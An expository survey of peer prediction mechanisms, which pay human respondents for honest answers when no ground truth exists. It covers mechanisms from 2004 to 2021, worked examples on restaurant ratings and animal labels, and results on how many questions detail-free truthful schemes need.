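# Eliciting truthful answers without ground truth: how many questions peer prediction needs

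## Paying for honest answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. Two or more respondents answer the same questions, and each one's payment depends on how her answers relate to those of another respondent, her peer. The calculation doesn't use the true answer, which may not exist (as with opinions of a film), may not be known until far in the future, or may cost too much to find out. The name comes from a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, and later work spans economics and computer science.

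Much of that literature deals with respondents who answer a batch of similar questions, and a central problem is how large the batch must be. Until 2019, the schemes with the strongest guarantees strictly required infinitely many questions. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, gave one that needs only twice as many questions as there are answer options, which means four for yes/no questions and ten for ratings from one to five stars. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proved that no scheme of the same kind can work with fewer.

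### Flat pay and pay for agreement

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, list everyday uses for such schemes: surveys about new products, restaurant reviews, image labels, and students' grading of one another's essays in large online courses. Labels and grades often do have a correct value, which an expert could supply for a fee. Shnayder and colleagues claim only that it is worth knowing how far a system can get without such checks, not that they are never available.

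In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) name two difficulties: respondents may save effort by answering at random or agreeing to give identical answers, and a respondent who believes she is in the minority may hide her opinion.

A flat fee does not help with the first difficulty, because respondents earn the same whether they answer honestly or click at random, and clicking at random is quicker. Google's Local Guides programme, launched in November 2015, gave participants points for star ratings and descriptions of places, and 200 contributions earned a terabyte of online storage, then worth $9.99 a month. Shnayder and colleagues remarked that this design rewarded quantity but not quality.

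Paying people when they agree looks better and turns out to fail on both counts. Suppose that Alice and Bob visit the same restaurants and say of each whether they would go back. Their private opinions come in pairs with these probabilities:

| | Bob thinks "yes" | Bob thinks "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice thinks "yes"** | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| **Alice thinks "no"** | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Alice and Bob each earn $1 when their answers match. If both are honest, they match with probability 0.60 (both "yes") + 0.10 (both "no") = 0.70, so each earns an average of 70 cents per restaurant. If Alice always says "yes" while Bob stays honest, she matches him whenever he thinks "yes" and earns an average of 75 cents. Her gain comes entirely from the restaurants she disliked, which are a quarter of the total. Bob thinks "yes" in 0.15/0.25 = 60% of those cases, so a false "yes" matches more often than an honest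 "no". Bob can reason the same way, and if both always say "yes", they earn the full dollar every time, even if they haven't eaten at any of the restaurants. Dissenting answers are the first to disappear when agreement is paid for, and *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) makes the same objection.

In the same table, Bob thinks "no" about 25% of all restaurants, but about 40% of those that Alice dislikes. He is still more likely to say "yes" about the restaurants she dislikes, but her opinion helps predict his. A scheme that pays for this dependence, rather than for raw agreement, can give Alice a reason to report an honest "no".

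### The model

In the standard model, two respondents answer a batch of T questions, called tasks, which all have the same C answer options. For each task, a respondent has a private answer, called her signal, and submits a report, which may differ from her signal. The joint distribution matrix U gives the probability of each pair of signals. In the running example, its rows are (0.60, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.10). The designer sees only the reports and computes payments from them using a fixed formula, called the mechanism.

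Respondents try to maximise their expected payment and have no other interest in what they report. This assumption rules out a reviewer who wants to send more customers to a particular restaurant, an example from Shnayder and colleagues. In the basic version, obtaining a signal also takes no effort, and an extension adds effort.

A strategy is a rule, possibly random, that turns signals into reports. It can be written as a C × C matrix in which each column lists the probabilities of the possible reports for one signal, so every column sums to one (a stochastic matrix). For a yes/no question, honesty is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Always saying "yes" has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its two columns are identical, so the report does not depend on the signal and the strategy is uninformative. Saying "no" for "yes" and "yes" for "no" has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This is a relabelling, a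 strategy that swaps answer names one for one. In the literature, relabellings are called permutation strategies, and honesty counts as the trivial case.

This notation is useful because it represents lying as matrix multiplication. If Alice plays the matrix A and Bob plays B, their reports follow the distribution A U Bᵀ, where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. When Alice always says "yes" and Bob is honest, the product has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0), and the 0.75 that she earned above is the sum of its diagonal. The designer must find a payment whose expected value falls, or at least never rises, when somebody multiplies U by a stochastic matrix.

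One of the two assumptions behind this is that the tasks are a priori similar, meaning that the signal pairs are independent draws from the same U. A batch that mixed famous restaurants with unknown ones would violate this, since Alice could guess Bob's likely answer from the restaurant's name. Kong's 2019 paper allows the respondents to disagree about U, and allows U to be asymmetric between them, provided that everyone accepts that the tasks are similar.

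Each respondent must also use a consistent strategy, which means applying one rule to every task separately. Shnayder and colleagues show that this assumption loses no generality for many payment formulas. If the expected payment is linear in the probabilities of the report pairs, and each respondent receives the tasks in an independent random order, then switching rules from task to task earns exactly what the average of those rules would earn. The formula in Kong's 2019 paper is not linear, so there the assumption rules out some strategies, such as looking over the whole batch first and then recommending exactly half of it (a joint-task strategy).

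Designers also want a mechanism to be detail-free, meaning that nobody needs to know U to run it, and minimal, meaning that respondents report only their signals and don't forecast what others will say. Shnayder and colleagues argue for minimal mechanisms on the grounds that forms asking for probabilities are cumbersome and people are bad at filling them in. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) count only a few mechanisms that have good incentives and need no assumptions about U, despite two decades of work.

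### Grades of truthfulness

"Honesty is the best strategy" can mean several things, and mechanisms differ in which of them they deliver.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strictly truthful | When the others are honest, honesty is each respondent's unique best reply |
| Informed truthful | Honesty by all is an equilibrium (nobody gains by changing strategy alone), pays at least as much as any other combination of strategies, and pays strictly more than uninformative ones |
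| Strongly truthful | Honesty by all pays strictly more than every other combination of strategies, except relabellings |
| Dominantly truthful | Honesty maximises a respondent's expected payment whatever the others do, and does so strictly, under stated conditions, when an informative peer is honest |

A flat fee meets none of the four requirements. A designer who knows U can easily achieve strict truthfulness, but that alone gives less protection than it seems to. In a variant of the running example, a match on "yes" pays $1 and a match on "no" pays $2. When Bob is honest, an Alice who thinks "yes" expects 80 cents from saying so and 40 cents from lying, and an Alice who thinks "no" expects 80 cents from honesty and 60 cents from lying. Honesty is therefore the unique best reply, and it earns each of them 80 cents on average. But if both always say "no", they earn $2 each, and neither can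 gain by deviating alone. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved in 2005, as Shnayder and colleagues recount, that some trap of this kind is unavoidable with two respondents, a single yes/no question and reports of signals only. Informed truthfulness is the requirement that rules out such traps.

Respondents can also collude after doing the work. Suppose two graders mark essays from one to five, and a grader who sees a "one" has reason to expect a "one" or a "two" from her colleague. The mechanism pays for identical grades and deducts the agreement expected by chance. If both graders report "one" whenever they think "one" or "two", their matches increase by more than the deduction does. They then earn more than honest graders would, so this mechanism is not informed truthful either, and the designer can no longer tell the two lowest grades apart.

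One repair is to count any two positively correlated answers as a match, so that respondents earn nothing extra by merging them, though they may not lose anything either. In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, respondents label photographs of animals, and "ape" and "monkey" are correlated with the same set of answers from a peer. Someone who writes "monkey" for both therefore earns exactly as much as an honest respondent. No combination of strategies beats honesty, so the mechanism is informed truthful, but the tie means that it is not strongly truthful. Shnayder and colleagues think this is good enough in practice, because people who have already formed an opinion will probably report it if lying brings them nothing. That is a guess about behaviour, and a designer who needs to separate apes from monkeys has reason to want a stronger guarantee.

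Dominant truthfulness concerns one respondent's choice with everyone else's held fixed, whereas informed and strong truthfulness compare whole combinations of strategies. Dominant truthfulness therefore does not guarantee that respondents earn the most when everyone is honest. One of Kong and Schoenebeck's schemes pays Alice for how much her report changes the forecast of Bob's, which can be measured by adding up the squared changes in probability. Suppose that when Alice reports "ape", the probability that Bob reports "ape" rises by 0.1, "monkey" rises by 0.1, and "leopard" falls by 0.2. The squares add up to 0.06. If Bob starts reporting "monkey" for both apes and monkeys, the two increases combine into a single 0.2 and the total becomes 0.08. Honesty is still Alice's best strategy whatever Bob does, but she earns more when he misreports this way.

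The strictness condition in the last row of the table varies from paper to paper. Kong and Schoenebeck's basic definition has none, so even a flat fee would satisfy it, and they define a strict version separately. In Kong's 2019 paper, honesty must pay strictly more than every strategy other than a relabelling, if the respondent believes at least one informative peer is honest. An informative peer is one for whom the determinant of U is not zero. In the running example the determinant is 0.60 × 0.10 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so Alice and Bob qualify. With two options, the determinant is zero only if the signals are independent, but with three or more it can be zero even when they are related. Kong's 2021 paper uses the same term for a weaker condition, that honesty pay strictly more than uninformative strategies. A reviewer who reports all her four-star opinions as five stars must earn less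 than she would by being honest under the 2019 definition, but may earn the same under the 2021 one.

### Why relabelling is an exception

If Alice and Bob both say the opposite of what they think, their reports follow a table with rows (0.10, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.60). Honest diners in a town full of bad restaurants would produce the same table, so a designer who does not know U cannot tell the two situations apart.

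Kong and Schoenebeck turn this observation into an impossibility proof. Call the original town A and the town full of bad restaurants B, and suppose that some detail-free mechanism always pays honesty strictly more than swapping. Then:

1. In A, honesty pays more than swapping.
2. Swapping in A pays the same as honesty in B, because the reports have the same distribution.
3. In B, honesty pays more than swapping.
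4. Swapping in B pays the same as honesty in A.

Together these imply that honesty in A pays more than itself, which is impossible. With more than two options the chain is longer but ends in the same contradiction, because repeating any relabelling enough times returns every name to its original option. The argument doesn't depend on the number of questions, so asking more of them doesn't help. If the designer knows that the respondents are interchangeable, the argument covers only the case where they all use the same relabelling.

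Little is lost if respondents all relabel their answers in the same way, such as by swapping "yes" and "no". Relabelling takes as much effort as honesty, requires coordination and earns nothing extra. The swapped reports still contain all the information, and a designer who knows even roughly which answer should be most common can swap them back.

### What a "constant number of questions" means

A detail-free mechanism has to work without prior knowledge of how respondents' opinions relate. It should pay people with similar tastes for agreeing and people with opposite tastes for disagreeing, and with many answer options the pattern can be more complicated than either. The mechanism can estimate the pattern from the reports, but an estimate from a finite batch contains errors, which weaken the guarantee of truthfulness.

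Shnayder and colleagues calculated that a mechanism of this sort needs on the order of C³ log(1/δ)/ε² tasks to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no combination of strategies pays more than ε above honesty. Halving ε quadruples the number of tasks, and no finite number of tasks brings ε down to zero.

In the title of Kong's 2019 paper, a "constant" number of questions means one that depends only on C. Her mechanism, which uses determinants of tables of counted answers, needs 2C questions, and with that many its guarantee is already exact, with ε and δ both zero. Asking more questions makes the payments vary less but doesn't change the incentives. The guarantee is about expected payments, and what a respondent actually receives for four answers, the minimum when C is 2, still depends heavily on chance.

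## One question, then two: mechanisms that relied on prior knowledge (2004–2016)

The earliest peer prediction schemes needed only one question because they relied on other information. In one, the designer knew the joint distribution matrix U in advance, and in another, a large crowd supplied forecasts along with its answers. Two later schemes, from 2013 and 2016, asked each respondent at least two questions, but the designer needed to know only which answers tend to go together.

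### Turning an answer into a forecast

In the running example, Alice's opinion helps predict Bob's, since he says "yes" to about 80% of the restaurants she likes and about 60% of those she dislikes. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the draft of the paper that gave the field its name, proposed paying for that information. Alice reports only her opinion. The designer, who knows U, converts it into the forecast of Bob's report that someone with that opinion would make, and pays her according to how well the forecast fits what Bob says.

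The payment comes from a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probabilities she stated and the outcome that occurred. A rule is proper if her expected payment is highest when she states what she believes, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected payment. A rule that pays her the probability she gave to the actual outcome isn't proper. If she believes "yes" has a 60% chance, she expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from reporting 60% and 0.60 from reporting 100%.

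Miller and colleagues list three rules that are strictly proper. If g(x) is the stated probability of the outcome x that occurred, they pay:

- quadratic: 2g(x) minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities
- logarithmic: ln g(x)
- spherical: g(x) divided by the square root of that sum of squares

The quadratic rule is the easiest to check. If a forecaster believes q and reports g, her expected score is 2Σqg − Σg², which equals Σq² − Σ(q − g)². The first term doesn't depend on her report. The second is the squared distance between q and g, so she does best by reporting q.

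In the running example, a "no" from Alice becomes the forecast (60% "yes", 40% "no"), and a "yes" becomes (80%, 20%). The quadratic rule then gives these payments to Alice, in dollars:

| | Bob says "yes" | Bob says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice says "yes"** | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| **Alice says "no"** | 0.68 | 0.28 |

If Alice thinks "no", she expects 0.6 × 68 + 0.4 × 28 = 52 cents from honesty and 44 cents from a false "yes". If she thinks "yes", she expects 68 cents from honesty and 60 cents from a false "no". Either lie costs her 8 cents, the squared distance between the two forecasts. Honesty is therefore her unique best reply as long as Bob is honest, so the mechanism is strictly truthful. The same argument works for any U in which different signals lead to different forecasts of the peer's report, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. Alice's best report switches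 from "no" to "yes" where she gives Bob a 70% chance of saying "yes", and later work built a geometric theory on such dividing lines.

Multiplying all the payments by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves honesty optimal. The designer can use the multiplier to compensate respondents for their effort. Suppose Alice skips the meal and guesses. She knows only that Bob likes 75% of restaurants, so her best report is "yes", which earns 62 cents on average. An honest diner averages 64 cents. If Alice values the effort of forming an opinion at 10 cents, the extra 2 cents won't persuade her, so the designer has to multiply every payment by more than five. Adding a constant can then eliminate negative payments. With three or more respondents, the designer can also balance the budget by charging each respondent what another earns, provided that the respondent being charged can't influence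 the other's payment.

### What the single-question design requires

The designer must compute the forecast that Alice would make. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that U has rows (0.30, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.30). A report of "yes" then becomes a forecast of 60% "yes", and a report of "no" becomes a forecast of 40%. But if Alice disliked the restaurant, she believes that Bob has a 60% chance of liking it. Reporting "yes" gets her scored on that belief, so she lies. The mechanism now pays her to say "yes" whether or not she liked the restaurant.

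Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, or letting respondents report their own prior beliefs, preferably before they try the product. The problem is harder when a respondent has a separate clue about her peer. In their example, an economist on an interdisciplinary panel judges proposals as economists do, but also has an idea of what the computer scientists will think. The designer's forecast leaves that idea out, so she may distort her rating to bring the forecast closer to what she believes. They suggest asking for a separate rating from the point of view of each discipline, so that respondents report all their useful clues.

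Even with a correct U, Alice and Bob each earn 92 cents per restaurant if both always say "yes", compared with an average of 64 cents if both are honest. Once both always say "yes", neither gains by deviating alone. A three-peer design that Jurca and Faltings published in 2009 removes equilibria of this kind, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) that it does so only if respondents never randomise and the designer knows all the relevant probabilities. Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen showed in 2014 that some uninformative equilibrium always remains, possibly one in which respondents randomise, so a designer using payments alone can at most make that equilibrium pay badly.

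It is less clear how often real respondents find these equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues report mixed experimental results, though they consider the evidence of a problem compelling. They cite a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues as evidence of the problem, and another from the same year, by Faltings and colleagues, in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to cause problems. The second experiment offered many more possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate on one.

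### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in *Science* in 2004, does not require the designer to know the prior. Each respondent answers the question and forecasts what percentage of the others will give each answer. To calculate the payment for an answer, the mechanism divides the share of respondents who gave it by the geometric mean of the shares they forecast for it, then takes the logarithm. An answer therefore earns money when it is more common than people predicted. A second payment rewards accurate forecasts.

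This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who dislikes a restaurant expects a larger share of people to dislike it than someone who enjoyed it would, so she also expects the average forecast to understate that share.

Suppose that five restaurants in eight are good, and 90% of diners would return to them, while three in eight are mediocre, and 50% would return. These figures exactly reproduce the table for Alice and Bob, since 5/8 × 0.81 + 3/8 × 0.25 = 0.60. Alice has just had a bad meal, which raises her probability that the restaurant is mediocre to 75%. Everyone else answers honestly and forecasts sensibly. If the restaurant is mediocre, 50% will say "no" and the average forecast will be about 28%, so "no" scores +0.57. If it is good, 10% will say "no" and the average forecast will be about 21%, so "no" scores −0.76. Alice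 therefore expects 0.75 × 0.57 − 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.24 from an honest "no". A similar calculation gives −0.21 for a false "yes", even though she still thinks that most diners would return.

The crowd must be large enough for the shares to reveal what kind of restaurant it is, and so large that one person's answer hardly changes them. In a large enough crowd, honesty is also the best-paid equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that this guarantee holds only as the number of respondents per question grows without limit, which is unaffordable when each answer costs money. It is also impossible in peer grading, where the number of essays grows with the number of students and each student can grade only a few. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012, but honesty is no longer the best-paid equilibrium in it, because respondents earn the maximum possible payment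 if they all blindly give the same answer.

### What a second question adds

If Alice and Bob both say "yes" about one restaurant, the designer can't tell whether they both liked it or both say "yes" to everything. With more restaurants, the designer can compare Alice's answer about one with Bob's answer about another. If they both say "yes" to everything, these answers will match too, and a shared opinion of a restaurant can't produce such matches because the answers are about different restaurants.

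Dasgupta and Ghosh built their mechanism on this comparison. In its simplest form, Alice earns $1 if she and Bob agree on a shared task, and loses $1 if her answer on a second task equals his answer on a third. The deduction offsets the agreement expected just from how often each of them gives each answer. The designer can average the deduction over more pairs of tasks without changing its expected value. In the running example, honest respondents agree on the shared task with probability 0.70 and on different tasks with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

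| Strategies | Agreement on a shared task | Agreement across tasks | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.075 |
| Alice always "yes", Bob honest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both always "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice reverses her answers, Bob honest | 0.30 | 0.375 | −0.075 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.075 |

Alice now earns nothing by always saying "yes", whether or not Bob does the same. If both reverse every answer, they earn as much as they would by answering honestly. This exception for relabellings is unavoidable, but reversing loses money if only one of them does it.

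Dasgupta and Ghosh had crowd workers and student graders in mind. In their model, each item is truly good or bad. A grader who makes no effort is right half the time, and one who tries is right more often, by a margin that may vary between graders. If two honest graders are right with probabilities p and q, and a share h of the items is good, the expected payment is proportional to (2p − 1)(2q − 1)h(1 − h). This rises with a grader's own accuracy as long as her peer does better than chance, so large enough payments give her a reason to make an effort. They prove that full effort with honest answers is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, provided that graders have no reason to treat one task differently from another.

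The last factor, h(1 − h), is a practical weakness because it makes the expected payment almost disappear when nearly all items are of one kind. At the same accuracy, a team checking images for content that appears in one image in a hundred would earn about 1/25 as much per task as it would if the content appeared in half of them. The designer can scale up the payments, but needs a bound on how lopsided the items are to know by how much.

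Another equilibrium remains, in which everyone guesses without effort and earns zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that it disappears if each task has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, who makes an effort and reports honestly. The mechanism doesn't use the trusted graders' identities, and the other graders don't need to know them. A grader who might be paired with a trusted grader gains from making an effort, and so does anyone who might be paired with that grader.

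The designer no longer needs to know U, but must know that the respondents' opinions are positively correlated. Dasgupta and Ghosh ensure this by assuming that graders who make an effort are right more often than not. If two people had opposite tastes, the same payments would penalize honesty.

### Correlated Agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh's results cover questions with two possible answers. When a question has more than two, different answers may be positively correlated, and respondents can then gain by reporting them as the same answer, as the graders who reported every "two" as a "one" did. Shnayder and colleagues dealt with this by changing what counts as a match.

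They start from the Delta matrix, which records how much more often each pair of signals occurs than it would by chance. Its entry for signals i and j is

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

where P(i, j) is the entry of U, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall frequencies of Alice's signal i and Bob's signal j. In the restaurant example, the entries are 0.60 − 0.75² = 0.0375 for "yes" and "yes", the same for "no" and "no", and −0.0375 for the two mixed pairs. Every row and column of a Delta matrix sums to zero, because the joint probabilities and the products add up to the same overall frequencies.

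For a three-answer example, suppose that Alice and Bob label animal photographs. Each of them sees an "ape" 30% of the time, a "monkey" 30% and a "leopard" 40%, and their signals have these joint probabilities:

| U | Bob: ape | Bob: monkey | Bob: leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: ape** | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| **Alice: monkey** | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| **Alice: leopard** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

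Subtracting the products of the overall frequencies gives the Delta matrix:

| Δ | Bob: ape | Bob: monkey | Bob: leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: ape** | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| **Alice: monkey** | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| **Alice: leopard** | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.14 |

If only identical answers count as matches, honest labellers expect the sum of the diagonal, 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.24. If both write "ape" for apes and monkeys alike, the two entries of 0.02 also count, and they expect 0.28.

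The Correlated Agreement mechanism replaces identity with the sign pattern of Delta. It works as follows:

1. The designer draws up a score table S, with 1 for every pair of answers whose Delta entry is positive and 0 for every other pair.
2. The designer picks one shared task at random as the bonus task, and two different tasks as penalty tasks, one answered by Alice and one by Bob. The respondents don't know which tasks will play which role.
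3. Each respondent receives the score of their two answers on the bonus task, minus the score of Alice's answer on her penalty task paired with Bob's answer on his.

In the example, pairing "ape" with "monkey" now counts as a match. Honest labellers expect the sum of all the positive entries, 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.28, so they no longer gain by merging the two answers.

The proof of informed truthfulness is short. Expected payment is linear in each respondent's strategy, so a strategy that randomises can't beat all of the fixed rules that it mixes. It is therefore enough to consider fixed rules, under which Alice reports F(i) when her signal is i and Bob reports G(j) when his is j. Their expected payment is

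Σ Δ(i, j) · S(F(i), G(j))

over all pairs of signals. Whatever rules they choose, each Delta entry is multiplied by either 0 or 1. The largest possible total therefore includes every positive entry and no negative one. Honest reports achieve exactly this, because S has its ones where Delta is positive.

We still need to show that uninformative strategies earn strictly less. If Alice always gives the same answer, the score doesn't depend on her signal i. For each of Bob's signals, the score is then multiplied by the sum of a column of Delta, and that sum is zero. Her expected payment is therefore zero whatever Bob does, while honest respondents expect a positive payment unless their signals are independent.

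### When two answers have the same pattern

Merging "ape" and "monkey" gives the same expected payment as honesty because their rows in Delta have the same signs. For the same reason, Alice still expects 0.28 if she swaps the two names while Bob is honest. Writing "leopard" for monkeys lowers her expected payment to 0.14. Shnayder and colleagues show that if Delta has no zero entries, ties of this kind occur exactly when two rows or two columns have identical signs. Other ties can arise when Alice and Bob use different relabellings that together leave the sign pattern unchanged.

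No other score table can remove these ties if the designer knows only the signs. Suppose a second population has the "ape" and "monkey" rows of Delta swapped. The signs are the same, so the designer would have to use the same scores. But honesty in the second population earns what Alice's swap earns in the first, and vice versa, so if honesty beat swapping in one population, it would lose to swapping in the other. The same reasoning applies to the ties from paired relabellings. Therefore, when Delta has no zeros, any rule of this form that chooses its scores from the signs alone can be strongly truthful only where Correlated Agreement is. In this sense, Correlated Agreement is maximally strongly truthful.

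For some distributions, including the one in the animal example, knowing the exact numbers doesn't help either. Let m be the total score that a scoring table gives to the pairs ape–ape and monkey–monkey, and let n be the total for the two mixed pairs. Honesty beats a one-sided swap by (0.05 − 0.02)(m − n), so strong truthfulness requires m to exceed n. But both labellers could merge the two answers, reporting either "ape" for both animals or "monkey" for both. The average payment from these two strategies exceeds the payment for honesty by 0.02(m − n), so at least one of them pays more than honesty. Shnayder and colleagues prove this for a family of such matrices, under rules that score one pair of answers at a time and subtract a penalty. Kong later got around this result by combining answers from several tasks in a different way.

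To see how often the problem arises, Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 grading questions with up to five grades. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule stays strongly truthful with more than two answers when each grade is positively correlated only with itself, which was true of about a third of the questions with three grades and none with four or five. Correlated Agreement was strongly truthful for roughly half of the questions, leaving aside ties from paired relabellings.

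Scales with more grades can avoid identical rows. On a five-point scale where each grade is positively correlated with itself and its neighbours, "one" is positively correlated with "one" and "two", while "two" is also positively correlated with "three". A grader who reports her "twos" as "ones" loses the payment for matches with "three", so she earns less. These estimates assume that the grades students submitted were their honest opinions, which the data couldn't confirm.

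### Why two tasks are enough when the signs are known

The mechanism needs an estimate of how often two answers would match by chance, and one comparison between answers to different tasks provides it. This estimate is noisy, but its expected value is correct, and the guarantee concerns only expected payments. Shnayder and colleagues ask each respondent to do at least two tasks, with at least one in common and at least three between them. Two tasks are enough if both respondents answer the same two and use consistent strategies. The designer can then score their answers to the first task and subtract the score for Alice's answer to the first paired with Bob's answer to the second. The number of tasks needed does not depend on the number of answer options.

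Since the payments depend only on signs, respondents needn't be equally perceptive, as long as every pair has the same sign pattern. They also don't need to know the probabilities, only to trust that the designer has the signs right.

The mechanism also rewards any correlation between answers, including one that the designer didn't want. Shnayder and colleagues note that students could grade essays by length, or by the average number of syllables per word, and that all the models at the time assumed they wouldn't. If two graders both mark the longer half of the essays "good" and the rest "bad", their answers always match, and each expects 50 cents per bonus task, with less effort than reading would take. Honest graders whose opinions were correlated like Alice and Bob's views of restaurants would expect 7.5 cents. Honesty pays best only if the positive Delta entries of the intended signal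 add up to more than those of any substitute. Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown proposed in 2016 that designers should instead check a random fraction of the answers against the truth, where a truth exists.

### Tasks that differ

Correlated Agreement also relies on tasks being a priori similar. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, studied an online map service whose users answer questions such as whether a restaurant is noisy or serves wine. The usual answer to one question is a poor guide to the usual answer to another, so a comparison across questions misestimates chance agreement.

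In a constructed example with three yes/no tasks, the designer uses the correct signs for each bonus task but takes the penalties from the other two tasks. Honest respondents lose about 8 cents on average, while someone who always gives the same answer and is paired with an honest peer gains about 15 cents.

The repair redefines Delta for each bonus task by subtracting the average chance agreement over all the pairs of tasks that could serve as penalties, instead of the chance agreement for that task. The payment rule then uses the signs of this adjusted matrix. Mandal and colleagues prove that the resulting mechanism is informed truthful if each adjusted matrix is symmetric and has no zero entries. But the designer now needs the overall frequency of each answer and a separate sign pattern for every type of task. Their data contained about 20,885 types, one for each combination of region,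 kind of business and question.

### Learning the signs from the reports

A designer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the answers. Shnayder and colleagues randomly split the tasks into two halves, estimate a Delta matrix from each half, and use its signs to score the other half, so no answer affects the score table for its own task.

The earlier proof shows that respondents have nothing to gain from distorting the estimate, for instance by misreporting in one half to get a favourable table for the other. Each Delta entry is multiplied by 0 or 1 under any score table, so even respondents who could choose the table couldn't expect to earn more than honest respondents do under the correct one.

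Sampling error remains. In the restaurant example, an estimate of a Delta entry from 30 pairs of honest answers has a standard error of about 0.038, as large as the entry itself, so roughly one batch in six would show the wrong sign. The score table would then reward disagreement, and honest respondents scored with it would expect to lose 7.5 cents per bonus task. More tasks make such errors rarer, and errors on entries close to zero do little harm. But no finite batch rules them out for every U, which is why the guarantee for the detail-free version includes ε and δ.

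The version for unlike tasks instead needs many respondents on each task. Mandal and colleagues put the number on the order of C log(T/δ)/ε² per task for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This number grows only linearly with C, although the matrix has C² entries, because n respondents give the designer on the order of n² pairs.

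## Paying for mutual information, at the price of unlimited questions (2016–2021)

Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, like Correlated Agreement with known signs, rewards honesty only if the peer cooperates. If Bob reverses his answers, an honest Alice loses money. In 2016, Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a more general principle: pay each respondent the mutual information between her reports and her peer's, a measure of how strongly the two depend on each other. With a suitable measure, honesty is Alice's best strategy whatever Bob does. But for the measures known at the time, no finite batch of answers was enough to pay the right amount, even on average.

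### Why lying cannot raise the payment

A suitable measure obeys the data processing inequality: altering one variable without looking at the other can't increase the measured dependence between them. It must also be symmetric, never negative, and zero for independent variables. Let X and Y be Alice's and Bob's signals, X̂ and Ŷ their reports, and MI the measure. Then

MI(X̂; Ŷ) ≤ MI(X; Ŷ) ≤ MI(X; Y)

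The left-hand side is what Alice earns with an arbitrary strategy, and the middle is what she earns by being honest. The first inequality holds because Alice bases her report only on her own signal, without seeing Bob's. This is true whatever Bob's strategy is, so honesty always maximises her payment. The second inequality applies the same rule to Bob, so both respondents earn the most when both are honest. If either plays an uninformative strategy, their reports are independent and they earn nothing.

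### Shannon information and its relatives

The best-known measure is Shannon mutual information. Let V be the table that would result if the two signals were independent, so that V(x, y) = P(x)P(y). Then

I = Σ U(x, y) ln[U(x, y)/V(x, y)]

In the restaurant example, the ratio U/V is 0.60/0.5625 = 1.07 when both think "yes", 0.8 when they disagree, and 1.6 when both think "no". The mutual information I is 0.0188, so at a dollar per unit each respondent would earn 1.9 cents.

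Shannon information belongs to a family that Kong and Schoenebeck call f-mutual information:

MI_f = Σ V(x, y) f(U(x, y)/V(x, y))

where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. (They write the ratio the other way up, which produces the same family.) Choosing f(a) = a ln a gives Shannon information. Choosing f(a) = |a − 1| gives the total variation, Σ|U − V|. In the restaurant example this is 0.15, twice the 7.5 cents that honest respondents expect from Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism.

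The data processing inequality follows from convexity. Suppose Alice reports x̂ with probability s(x̂|x) when her signal is x. Her strategy multiplies each entry of both U and V by s(x̂|x) and sums over x. The new ratio for (x̂, y) is therefore a weighted average of the old ratios for (x, y) across all x, with weights s(x̂|x)V(x, y). A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function, so the sum over all pairs can't rise.

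It falls strictly if f is strictly convex and Alice gives the same report for signals with different ratios. The function |a − 1| isn't strictly convex. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at 1, so averaging ratios on the same side of 1 doesn't lower the payment. Correlated Agreement, which pays honest respondents half the total variation, therefore can't penalise a labeller who writes "ape" for both apes and monkeys. Paying by Shannon information penalises her only slightly. In the animal example with an honest Bob, her payment falls from 0.181 to 0.178.

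Kong and Schoenebeck prove strictness only for tables in which no two pairs of answers have the same ratio. This excludes every symmetric table, including the one for Alice and Bob. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) requires only stochastic relevance, the condition that Miller and colleagues used. No weaker condition is enough, because a respondent whose forecast of her peer's report is the same for two signals has no reason to report them differently.

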